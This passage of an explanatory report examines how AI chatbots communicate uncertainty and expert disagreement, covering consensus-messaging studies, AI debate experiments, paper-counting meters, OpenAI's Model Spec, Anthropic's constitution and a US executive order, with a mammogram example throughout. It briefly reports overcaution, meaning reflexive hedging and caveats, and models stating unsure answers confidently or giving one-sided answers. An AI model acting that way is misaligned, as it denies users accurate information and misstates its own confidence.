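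People may expect an argument when they imagine a discussion, so another experiment put the phrases in newspaper headlines. Participants estimated how many of 100 climate scientists would agree with each forecast, and gave higher numbers for "a small possibility" than for "unlikely". The difference was large for a forecast about temperature (1.17 times the typical spread in answers) and small for one about rainfall (0.21). In a further experiment, people also inferred more agreement from a plain range of 10% to 33% than from "unlikely".

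Juanchich and colleagues suggest that people often use "unlikely" in conversation to contradict someone who sounds too sure. Their experiments covered only climate forecasts, but a chatbot that calls a side effect "unlikely" might also lead some users to think doctors disagree about it. The chatbot could instead say "about a 5% chance" and state in a separate sentence whether doctors agree.

### Telling people that experts agree

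The public greatly underestimates how much scientists agree about climate change. Between 97% and 99.9% of the peer-reviewed literature supports the view that human activity is changing the climate. But in recent surveys in six European countries, average estimates of the consensus ranged from 65% in the United Kingdom to 71% in Ireland. These figures come from *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024).

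Researchers have tried to correct this by telling people that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. An early national experiment, *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (2015), led to the "gateway" theory, in which people who learn of the consensus become more convinced and more worried, and those changes increase their support for public action. The link to support is indirect and relies on a statistical model of which changes went together, so the evidence for it is weaker than a direct comparison between people who did and did not see the message.

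Većkalov and colleagues made that comparison among 10,527 people in 27 countries. The table gives the effects as a share of the typical spread in answers.

| Outcome | Effect of the consensus message |
|---|---|
| Perceived agreement among scientists | 0.47 |
| Beliefs about climate change | 0.06 to 0.10 |
| Worry about climate change | 0.05 (possibly zero) |
| Support for public action | No direct effect |

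Two earlier reviews that combined many experiments had found similar results, with an effect of 0.56 on perceived agreement and about 0.1 on beliefs and worry. Part of the effect on perceived agreement may be recall, because participants read a figure for scientific agreement and were then asked how far scientists agree. The 27-country sample was also unrepresentative, with 68% of participants holding a degree.

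Some psychologists expect the message to fail, or even backfire, with people whose politics or identity conflicts with it. Studies have found effects among American conservatives that were smaller than, similar to or larger than those in other groups, and one found that the message backfired. The most recent reviews found no overall difference by ideology. In the 27-country test, the message worked better on people who trusted climate scientists less and on people on the political right, who had more to correct.

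Većkalov and colleagues also tried a longer message, which added that 88% of climate experts consider climate change a crisis. It was no more effective than the short one.

An AI answer about the state of a debate should mainly give users an accurate idea of how far experts agree, and the message changed people's perception of that agreement most. The results may disappoint a campaigner who wants support for climate policy, but a user who learns about the consensus and still has doubts is at least better informed. However, the experiments concern a near-universal consensus that researchers have measured repeatedly. For a question like whether to have mammograms at 42, an AI system would have no such percentage to quote and should not invent one.

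### Giving both sides the same space

If telling people about a consensus makes them see more agreement, presenting two unequal sides as equals might make them see less. *The gateway (mis)belief model* (2025) describes how people use agreement among scientists as a shortcut, assuming that a consensus is probably correct. False balance in an answer prevents people from using this shortcut or misleads them when they do.

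*AI Comes for Academics. Can We Rely on It?*, from McGill University's Office for Science and Society, reports a writer's tests of eight AI platforms in September 2025. When asked about the benefits of homeopathy for respiratory infections, ChatGPT left the user to choose between homeopaths and the scientific consensus. Most of the other platforms handled the question well, though Microsoft's Copilot more or less endorsed homeopathy.

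*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when a true and a false position get equal space. The researchers recruited 68 people, half with mainstream and half with sceptical views about COVID-19, to judge whether claims about the disease were true. The researchers had expert-verified answers for all the claims. In the debates, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides over three rounds, citing sources, and the participant could question either one. In other sessions, a single GPT-4o adviser argued for a side chosen at random, so it was right only about half the time.

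| Participants | Format | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| All | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Mainstream views | Single adviser | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | Debate | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Sceptical views | Single adviser | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Giving the false side equal space did not make people less accurate overall. Participants with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser. People's confidence after a debate was also a better guide to whether they were right. For participants with sceptical views, the difference in final accuracy between the two formats was not statistically significant.

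The comparison favours debate, because few people would keep using an adviser that was wrong half the time. The paper's figures imply that participants ended up right in 84% of sessions when the adviser argued for the truth and in 37% when it argued against it. If a is the share of the time the adviser is right, and people behave the same way, the adviser matches the debates when

84a + 37(1 − a) = 70

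This gives a = 0.70, so a plain answer might serve people better than a debate on questions that a chatbot gets right more than about 70% of the time.

Participants judged whether claims were true, not how much scientists agreed on them, so the experiment doesn't show whether a debate keeps people from noticing a consensus. They also spent about 11 minutes on each task. Someone who only skims two short lists of arguments on a phone may conclude that the question is open.

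An answer could instead set out the main positions, who holds each one, and on what evidence. It would give each position space according to its support. For homeopathy, the answer would give the scientific view and briefly mention that homeopaths reject it. For mammograms at 42, it would include the advice of all three expert bodies. This format is still a proposal, and the most similar method that has been tested is AI debate.

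### Meters that count papers

Some AI products summarise a debate in a chart. Consensus, a search tool for research papers, sometimes adds a "Consensus Meter" to its answers, a coloured bar showing how many sources fall under "yes", "possibly", "mixed" or "no". Its free mode summarises up to 10 papers from their abstracts, while its paid modes cover up to 20 or 50. According to McGill OSS, the bar is based on a limited number of papers and doesn't seem to take their quality into account.

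The bar often contradicted the text beside it. When the writer asked whether ivermectin can treat cancer, the text reported too little evidence in humans, but most of the bar showed "yes". Bars on craniosacral therapy for chronic pain and essential oils for memory were similarly skewed towards "yes".

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a tool finds ten papers on whether a drug treats cancer.

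| Papers | Answer |
|---|---|
| 7 studies in cells or mice | Yes |
| 2 small trials in people | Mixed |
| 1 large trial in people | No |

The bar would show 70% "yes", although none of the trials in people found a clear benefit. Someone assessing the evidence would set aside the mouse studies for this question and give the large trial the most weight. A count measures only the amount of evidence, but IPCC authors must also consider its type, quality and consistency.

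A small number of papers can also misrepresent a debate. Even if a tool drew ten papers at random from a large and evenly divided literature, at least seven would be on the same side about a third of the time. And the papers are not a random sample, because they depend on the wording of the question. The tool gave a favourable answer when the writer asked about the "benefits" of cupping, but it found different papers and gave a more sceptical answer when asked about the "scientific consensus".

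One writer made these checks in 2025, and the product may have improved since. The checks covered what the tool displays, not how users interpret it. But the name "Consensus Meter" suggests that the bar measures agreement among experts. A count of papers can't measure that, because one research team may write many papers and most experts on a subject may have written none of those counted. A developer could replace the bar with separate ratings for evidence and agreement, like the IPCC's, but the system would then have to judge the quality of the studies.

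### Marking single claims in a long answer

When only one claim in a long answer is doubtful, a single confidence meter can't show which. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that marks doubtful words, sentences and passages, and lists them with the most doubtful first. For each one, the tool explains what might be wrong and suggests a way to check.

In a test of U-Lens, 18 people each checked two AI-written texts as if preparing them for a teammate. They used U-Lens for one text, and for the other they saw a label on every sentence showing low, medium or high support. They could make only five checks per text.

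| | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes |
| Checks spent on statements without errors (of 5) | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Correct judgements about the checked statements | 62.5% | 72.5% |

The savings in time and wasted checks were statistically significant, so U-Lens clearly helped people decide where to look. The gain in correct judgements was not statistically significant, and 18 participants were too few to establish whether people also judged better once they had looked.

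Six participants also worried that following the marks fragmented their reading or made them overlook other parts of the text. Readers can take a missing mark to mean that a claim is safe to trust. One participant said that if an error appeared in an unmarked sentence, "there is no way I would verify that sentence".

U-Lens marks possible errors, not disagreement among experts. It might not mark "Women should start mammograms at 40", because that claim correctly repeats one panel's advice. A developer could add a separate mark for disputed claims that opens a short summary of the positions. But the system would have to detect the dispute, and in the biomedical tests described earlier, models recognised only about half of the real conflicts.

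### One recommendation in three versions

The mammogram question can show how these ideas would look in practice. Suppose a woman of 42 at average risk asks whether she should start having mammograms. A flat answer might be:

> Yes. You should start now and have a mammogram every two years.

An answer that hedges throughout might be:

> It may be worth considering, but guidelines vary and the evidence is somewhat uncertain. The best choice could depend on several factors, so you might want to talk to your doctor.

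A third version separates what experts agree on from what they dispute.

| Part of the answer | Text |
|---|---|
| What experts agree on | Expert bodies largely agree that women at average risk should have regular mammograms from 50 to 74. |
| What they dispute | They disagree about your age group. The US Preventive Services Task Force recommends starting at 40. The American College of Physicians advises you to discuss it with your doctor. A Canadian panel suggests no routine screening before 50, but would offer it to women who want it after hearing the benefits and harms. |
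| Why | The US panel found no trial designed to compare starting ages. Its computer models suggest that starting at 40 instead of 50 prevents about 1.3 more deaths per 1,000 women over a lifetime of screening. A woman who has a mammogram every year for ten years has a 50% to 60% chance of at least one false alarm. The panels weigh these benefits and harms differently. |
| What would change the advice | If your risk is above average, this advice may not apply to you. If false alarms would trouble you little, you have more reason to start now. If they would trouble you a lot, you have more reason to wait. A trial comparing starting ages could settle part of the dispute. |

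The flat answer leaves out the dispute, and the hedged one leaves out who recommends what. The third version gives the woman the information she needs to decide. Its last row follows Andrews and colleagues' suggestion that guidelines explain how the best choice depends on a patient's values.

The third version's estimate of deaths is hard to compare with its false-alarm figure, because the first covers a lifetime of screening and the second covers ten years of yearly tests. A better answer would give both for the same schedule. The third version is also much longer than the other two, and Steyvers and colleagues found that extra length made people surer of an answer without helping them judge it. A chatbot could start with one sentence, such as "Experts disagree about starting at your age, so it depends partly on how you feel about false alarms", and offer the rest on request.

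Researchers have tested some of the features that such an answer could use, mostly outside chatbots. The rest are proposals.

| Feature | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers beside probability words | Tested on IPCC sentences | More readings matched the intended meaning |
| "A small possibility" instead of "unlikely" | Tested on climate forecasts | People inferred more agreement among scientists |
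| A statement that experts agree | Tested on climate change | Large effect on perceived agreement, small effect on beliefs |
| Wording about agreement in a chatbot's answer | Tested by Warren and colleagues on settled questions | Effect on ratings similar to that of other confidence displays |
| Two AI systems arguing opposite sides | Tested on claims with known answers | More accurate than a single adviser that was right half the time |
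| Marks on doubtful claims | Tested on 18 people | Faster checking, no clear gain in accuracy |
| A meter that counts papers | In use; one writer checked its output | Several misleading bars |
| Separate ratings for evidence and agreement | IPCC practice; a proposal for chatbots | Survey of IPCC authors only |
| Several positions with the support for each | Proposal | AI debate is the nearest test |
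| Agreed, disputed, why, and what would change the advice | Proposal | None for the whole format |

A developer who adopts the four-part format should let the system leave parts out. A woman of 60 at average risk of breast cancer needs only the advice to have regular mammograms, perhaps with a note that expert bodies differ on how often. If every answer has to include a dispute, the system may present one that doesn't exist, because models already report conflicts that their sources don't contain.

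## Who decides what counts as settled, and what are AI systems told to do?

For most chatbots, the developer has the first say over which claims about mammograms belong under "what experts agree on" and which under "what they dispute". It writes down how its models should behave, trains them to follow those instructions, and lets businesses and users change some of the instructions. The US government also sets conditions for the language models it buys.

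### What OpenAI asks for when a model is unsure

OpenAI publishes its instructions in the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's "formal framework for model behavior". The October 2025 version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), has detailed guidance on uncertainty. Its rule of thumb is that a model should mention uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, change what the user does. The model should be more explicit when it is less sure or when a mistake could cause more harm.

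OpenAI also ranks the possible outcomes, from best to worst:

1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

This ranking puts giving no answer above giving a wrong one, unlike the tests that reward guessing. It also puts a hedged right answer below a confident one, so a model that hedges everything does worse than one that hedges only when it has reason to.

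By default, models should express doubt in ordinary language and avoid percentages unless someone asks for them. A model with a plausible guess might write "I think", and one that doubts its sources might write "if my sources are correct". Models should give uncertain quantities as round numbers or ranges. In OpenAI's example, a question asks how many species of large animals died out in the last ice age, and "100-150" is an acceptable answer but "127" is not.

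Conversational hedges make an answer easy to read, but research on IPCC reports gives a reason to doubt them as a default. Readers understood probability words better with numbers beside them. A user can ask for a percentage, but most people don't know that a model's "I think" may be only loosely related to its accuracy.

OpenAI lists five causes of uncertainty: limits in the model's knowledge or reasoning, outdated information, unclear requests, facts that nobody can establish, and predictions about the future. The list doesn't include disagreement among experts, so a model that followed only this part of the guidance could treat a question about mammograms at age 42 as a gap in its knowledge, look up one panel's advice, and answer without expressing uncertainty.

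### Turning the ranking into a decision rule

The ranking doesn't say how sure a model should be before it drops a hedge. That depends on how much better or worse each outcome is than the next. Suppose the five outcomes are worth 1, 0.7, 0, −0.5 and −2. These values are only illustrative. If the model's chance of being right is p, the average value of each choice is

flat answer = p × 1 − (1 − p) × 2 = 3p − 2

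hedged answer = p × 0.7 − (1 − p) × 0.5 = 1.2p − 0.5

no answer = 0

A hedged answer beats silence when 1.2p is greater than 0.5, which means a confidence above about 42%. A flat answer beats a hedged one when 3p − 2 is greater than 1.2p − 0.5, which simplifies to 1.8p > 1.5, or a confidence above about 83%.

| Chance of being right | Flat answer | Hedged answer | No answer | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
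| 30% | −1.10 | −0.14 | 0 | No answer |
| 60% | −0.20 | 0.22 | 0 | Hedge |
| 90% | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0 | Answer flatly |

Higher stakes raise both thresholds. The next table multiplies the harm of wrong answers, hedged or not, and leaves the value of right answers unchanged.

| Harm of a wrong answer | Hedge instead of staying silent above | Answer flatly above |
|---|---|---|
| One-fifth as great (a film quiz) | 13% | 50% |
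| As in the example | 42% | 83% |
| Three times as great | 68% | 94% |
| Ten times as great (a drug dose) | 88% | 98% |

A system that uses one cut-off for every question will therefore be too cautious about films or not cautious enough about drugs. Varying the cut-off is consistent with OpenAI's instruction to consider the consequences of an error.

The values also rest on the assumption that a hedge removes three-quarters of the harm of a wrong answer, changing its value from −2 to −0.5. The impersonal hedges that Kim and colleagues tested had a much smaller effect. They reduced people's errors by just over a fifth when the AI was wrong, and their right answers by about an eighth when it was right. If hedging shrinks the values of wrong and right answers in the same proportions, a hedged right answer is worth about 0.87 and a hedged wrong one about −1.55. Hedging is then the best choice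 only between about 64% and 78% confidence, instead of between 42% and 83%. Below about 64%, a user who is likely to ignore the hedge is better off with no answer.

All of this requires a well-calibrated estimate of p and a question with a right answer, so the ranking can't determine how a model should answer a 42-year-old woman whose choice depends on what she cares about.

### How OpenAI treats contested questions

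OpenAI has a separate rule for disagreement, under which models should take an objective point of view. On factual questions, they should emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, they should generally give the relevant laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. Questions about fundamental human rights are an exception. For example, models should say plainly that slavery is wrong.

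When a question has several significant views, a model should give the best arguments for each and divide its attention "proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support". It should answer plainly and avoid "false neutrality" if there is no valid opposing view. For example, a model asked whether tall people should be allowed to play sports should say yes, and answering "This is a complex question with many differing perspectives" counts as a violation.

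Acceptance and evidence usually match, but the rule doesn't cover cases where they differ. In the 1990s, for example, doctors widely accepted hormone therapy, though the evidence for it was weak. Acceptance also depends on whose opinion counts. A model that gave views attention in proportion to their acceptance among American adults would mislead someone asking about evolution.

The rule's examples mostly have little to do with this difficulty. They include adopting a dog versus buying one from a breeder, taxing the wealthy, affirmative action, and celebrating Independence Day. None is a medical dispute in which expert panels read similar evidence and give different advice.

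OpenAI has decided that its models should treat the question of whether they are conscious as open. A model that is asked should say that the matter is under debate, and a flat "no" is a violation. OpenAI calls this a practical choice that it believes reflects the current scientific consensus. Whether or not that is correct, a user who is told that the question is unresolved is getting OpenAI's judgement about the state of the debate as well as the model's.

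A business that builds on OpenAI's models may instruct them to argue one side of a debate instead of presenting it evenly, for instance by answering as an opponent of affirmative action. OpenAI acknowledges that users may not know about such an instruction. In ChatGPT itself, OpenAI forbids outside customisation that would introduce biases or omissions and undermine users' ability to form informed opinions.

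### The 2026 revision

OpenAI replaced this version on 29 October 2026 with one organised around five values, including honesty and human agency. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgement in cases their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that honesty in the new version includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain of.

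The revision also changes what a model may say about its own views. In 2025, one approved reply to a question about affirmative action was that the model had no opinions on it. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a model can now take a side when someone asks it to and should otherwise be objective. This gives users more of what they ask for, but on a contested question they could mistake the side the model takes for the answer.

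*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the two versions and finds them similar in philosophy and practice, so the basic approach to uncertainty has probably survived. But OpenAI retired most of its detailed style guidance, and may have dropped rules about wording, such as the one on percentages. Mowshowitz's main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. The 2025 examples of objectivity have much the same weakness.

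### What Anthropic asks of Claude

Askell and Carlsmith explain in *Claude's Constitution* that Anthropic relies less on specific rules and generally prefers to cultivate judgement and good values in its Claude models. They accept that rules are more predictable and make violations easier to identify, but argue that rules fail in situations nobody anticipated. They also worry that a rigid rule, such as always recommending professional help when a conversation turns emotional, may teach a model to care more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to.

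A model trained to end every medical answer with "talk to your doctor" might likewise learn that caveats exist to protect the speaker. Askell and Carlsmith reject help given in a "hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt way".

Under the constitution, Claude should be calibrated, conveying neither more nor less confidence than it has. Its confidence should follow the evidence and sound reasoning, even when these conflict with the position of an official scientific or government body. A system that had followed this principle in the 1990s could have told women that the evidence for hormone therapy was weaker than their doctors' advice suggested. But a system that follows it and misreads the evidence could contradict an official body that is right. An answer protects the user better if it also gives the official position and explains why the two differ.

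On contested political questions, Anthropic wants Claude to offer balanced information and generally not to volunteer opinions. Claude should hold back mainly on questions where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so, even if some people will dislike the answer. This is close to the distinction between settled and contested questions, but Claude has to apply it case by case, and users cannot look up in advance which questions it will treat as settled.

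OpenAI's rules are easier to check, while Anthropic's approach can adapt to a question that is partly settled and partly contested. Both companies keep the final say over the instructions. OpenAI writes the Spec and sets limits on how developers and users can direct a model, and Anthropic describes its constitution as the final authority on its vision for Claude.

### What the US government requires

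On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets two principles for large language models that federal agencies buy. That December, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo telling agencies how to apply the two principles.

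The first principle, "truth-seeking", requires models to be truthful when users want facts or analysis and to prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. They must also "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". This is more specific than OpenAI's list of causes in that it includes contradictory information, which is often what a system finds when it searches for sources on a question that experts dispute. The principle doesn't specify who decides which information is reliable.

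The second principle is "ideological neutrality". Models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate answers in favour of ideological dogmas. The order's example of such a dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion. According to a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgements in a model's answers unless the user prompts for them.

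The word "intentionally" limits what the rule can achieve, because a model may lean to one side without anyone planning it, as a result of the text it learned from or the answers that human raters preferred. The rule also can't be neutral about what counts as ideology, since the order names a dogma on one side of American politics and leaves officials to identify others. A developer could reasonably regard a sentence about discrimination as a research finding while an official regards it as dogma.

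Government Executive (2025) reported that the memo asked agencies to modify existing contracts as well as new ones, and gave them until 11 March 2026 to update their internal policies. What a seller has to disclose depends on how close it is to the model's developer. According to Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025), agencies should avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Without that data, an agency has to judge neutrality from documents and the model's answers.

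Agencies were still putting the order into practice in May 2026, when the Department of Energy (2026) issued a document on the two principles, which it said agencies must enforce when they buy language models. The order applies to government purchases, so it doesn't directly control what ChatGPT or Claude tells a woman at home about mammograms. It could affect her indirectly if a developer prefers to train one model for all its customers.

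### Do models follow their instructions?

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements from the developers' published guidelines. The researchers generated questions to test each statement and had the developers' own models judge the answers. They regard this as a minimum standard, because a model should at least satisfy its developer's rules when the developer's own model is the judge. They found systematic inconsistencies, including compliance gaps of up to 20%.

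OpenAI has tested how well its own models comply with the Spec. The later GPT-5 models in the test scored in the mid-to-high 80s. In earlier generations, models that reason before answering, such as o3, complied distinctly more often than those that don't, such as GPT-4o. OpenAI believes the improvement in newer models is partly genuine, but points out that some increase was to be expected because older models were trained before the Spec took its current form.

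An overall score covers many kinds of behaviour, from obeying the right person's instructions to refusing dangerous requests, so a model could score 87% and still routinely leave out disputes. Results on narrower tests are less favourable. Without special instructions, o3 left out about a third of the conflicts in the test by Nachshoni and colleagues. OpenAI also wants the facts in an answer to stay the same however a user phrases the question, but GPT-5 deep research often gave one-sided answers to leading questions from Venkit and colleagues. Their audit predates the October 2025 Spec, so it doesn't test compliance with that version, but it found the kind of answer the rule is meant to prevent.

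For Claude, the nearest evidence concerns calibration. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 sometimes confidently stated answers it was unsure of, which fails to meet the constitution's standard. Both companies say their models do not always behave as intended.

Rules about objectivity are also harder to test than rules about arithmetic, because the judge must first determine whether the question is contested. A judge that treats a question as settled will mark a balanced answer as false neutrality, while one that treats it as open will mark a direct answer as biased. When the judge and the model come from the same developer, both may make the same mistake about the debate, and the model will pass.

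### Three views of what a system should do

People who want AI systems to handle disputes well can still disagree about the system's job. It could report what experts think, weigh the evidence itself, or set out the main views and let the user judge.

One argument for reporting expert consensus is that few people can assess 40 trials, and the tests by Zhang and colleagues showed that models are not yet reliable at it either. A consensus comes from many people who have had separate chances to notice a mistake. Users can also check it, because a guideline has an author, a date and a published method.

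Some argue that chatbots could make expertise central to public debate again. On social media, a confident amateur can reach more people than a careful specialist. A chatbot that draws on guidelines and research reviews could explain expert opinion in plain language to people who would never read those sources, and answer their follow-up questions. Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment gives this some support, because people who leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together after talking to an AI. But people can converge on a mistake, and the experiment doesn't show that participants moved toward what experts think.

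Critics of the argument can point out that a chatbot passes on the views of whichever experts its training, search results and developer favour. On mammograms, the radiology societies and the ACP can each claim to be the relevant experts, so a system that picks one takes a side. A dominant chatbot could also make errors harder to correct. If one had existed in the 1990s and repeated the guidelines on hormone therapy to every patient, fewer women might have come across a doctor or writer who doubted them. And if the people who write guidelines consult the same few models, their agreement will be weaker evidence because they will no longer have reached it independently.

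Having an AI system weigh the evidence itself would answer some of these objections. Expert bodies update their advice slowly, and some of their firmest advice has little evidence behind it. Officials can also come under political pressure. A system that reads the trials could tell users that the evidence for a recommendation is weak before the next guideline appears. It would help most where scientists still disagree, but models also make the most mistakes there. A popular model that misjudges the evidence can also mislead far more people than a single doctor could.

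The strongest reason to leave the judgement to users is that many decisions belong to them. OpenAI's 2025 Spec describes forming opinions as "a core part of human autonomy and personal identity". Only the woman of 42 knows how much a false alarm would trouble her. The new Spec, as Mowshowitz quotes it, warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", but it also asks the model to raise information and consequences the person may have overlooked.

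Setting out the views is not fully neutral, because someone has to choose which ones to include, in what order and at what length. It also leaves users to judge between the views, which they may have no way to do. A patient who hears that two groups of researchers disagree about a drug's effect on the kidneys has learned something true, but still can't tell which group is more likely to be right.

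The table applies each approach to a settled fact, a live dispute about evidence and a question of values.

| | Are humans changing the climate? | How many deaths does starting mammograms at 40 prevent? | Is that benefit worth the false alarms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Report expert consensus** | Works well. Scientists nearly all agree, and the system can say so. | Works only in part. The system can report that panels use different evidence and methods. | Works badly. A panel's advice includes its own view of what matters. |
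| **Weigh the evidence** | Gives the same answer, with an added chance of error. | Could help most, if the system is good enough and shows its reasons. | Fails. The system would have to supply the values itself. |
| **Set out the views** | Risks false balance. | Honest, but may leave the user unable to choose. | Works well, if the user also gets the figures. |

No approach does well on all three questions, and both developers ask their models to combine approaches by stating clear facts plainly, giving the evidence where it is mixed, and holding back on values. That seems right, but it depends on first sorting the question correctly. The mammogram question involves clear facts, mixed evidence and values, and a system that treats it all as medical fact will answer "start at 40" without detecting any conflict with its instructions.

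Sorting is also where a developer, a government or a business customer has the most influence and where a user is least likely to notice it. A user has nothing to challenge in the answer "experts agree", but if the answer is "the US, Canadian and ACP panels all favour regular mammograms from 50 to 74", the user can object that radiologists would put it differently, or ask why those three panels are the ones that count.
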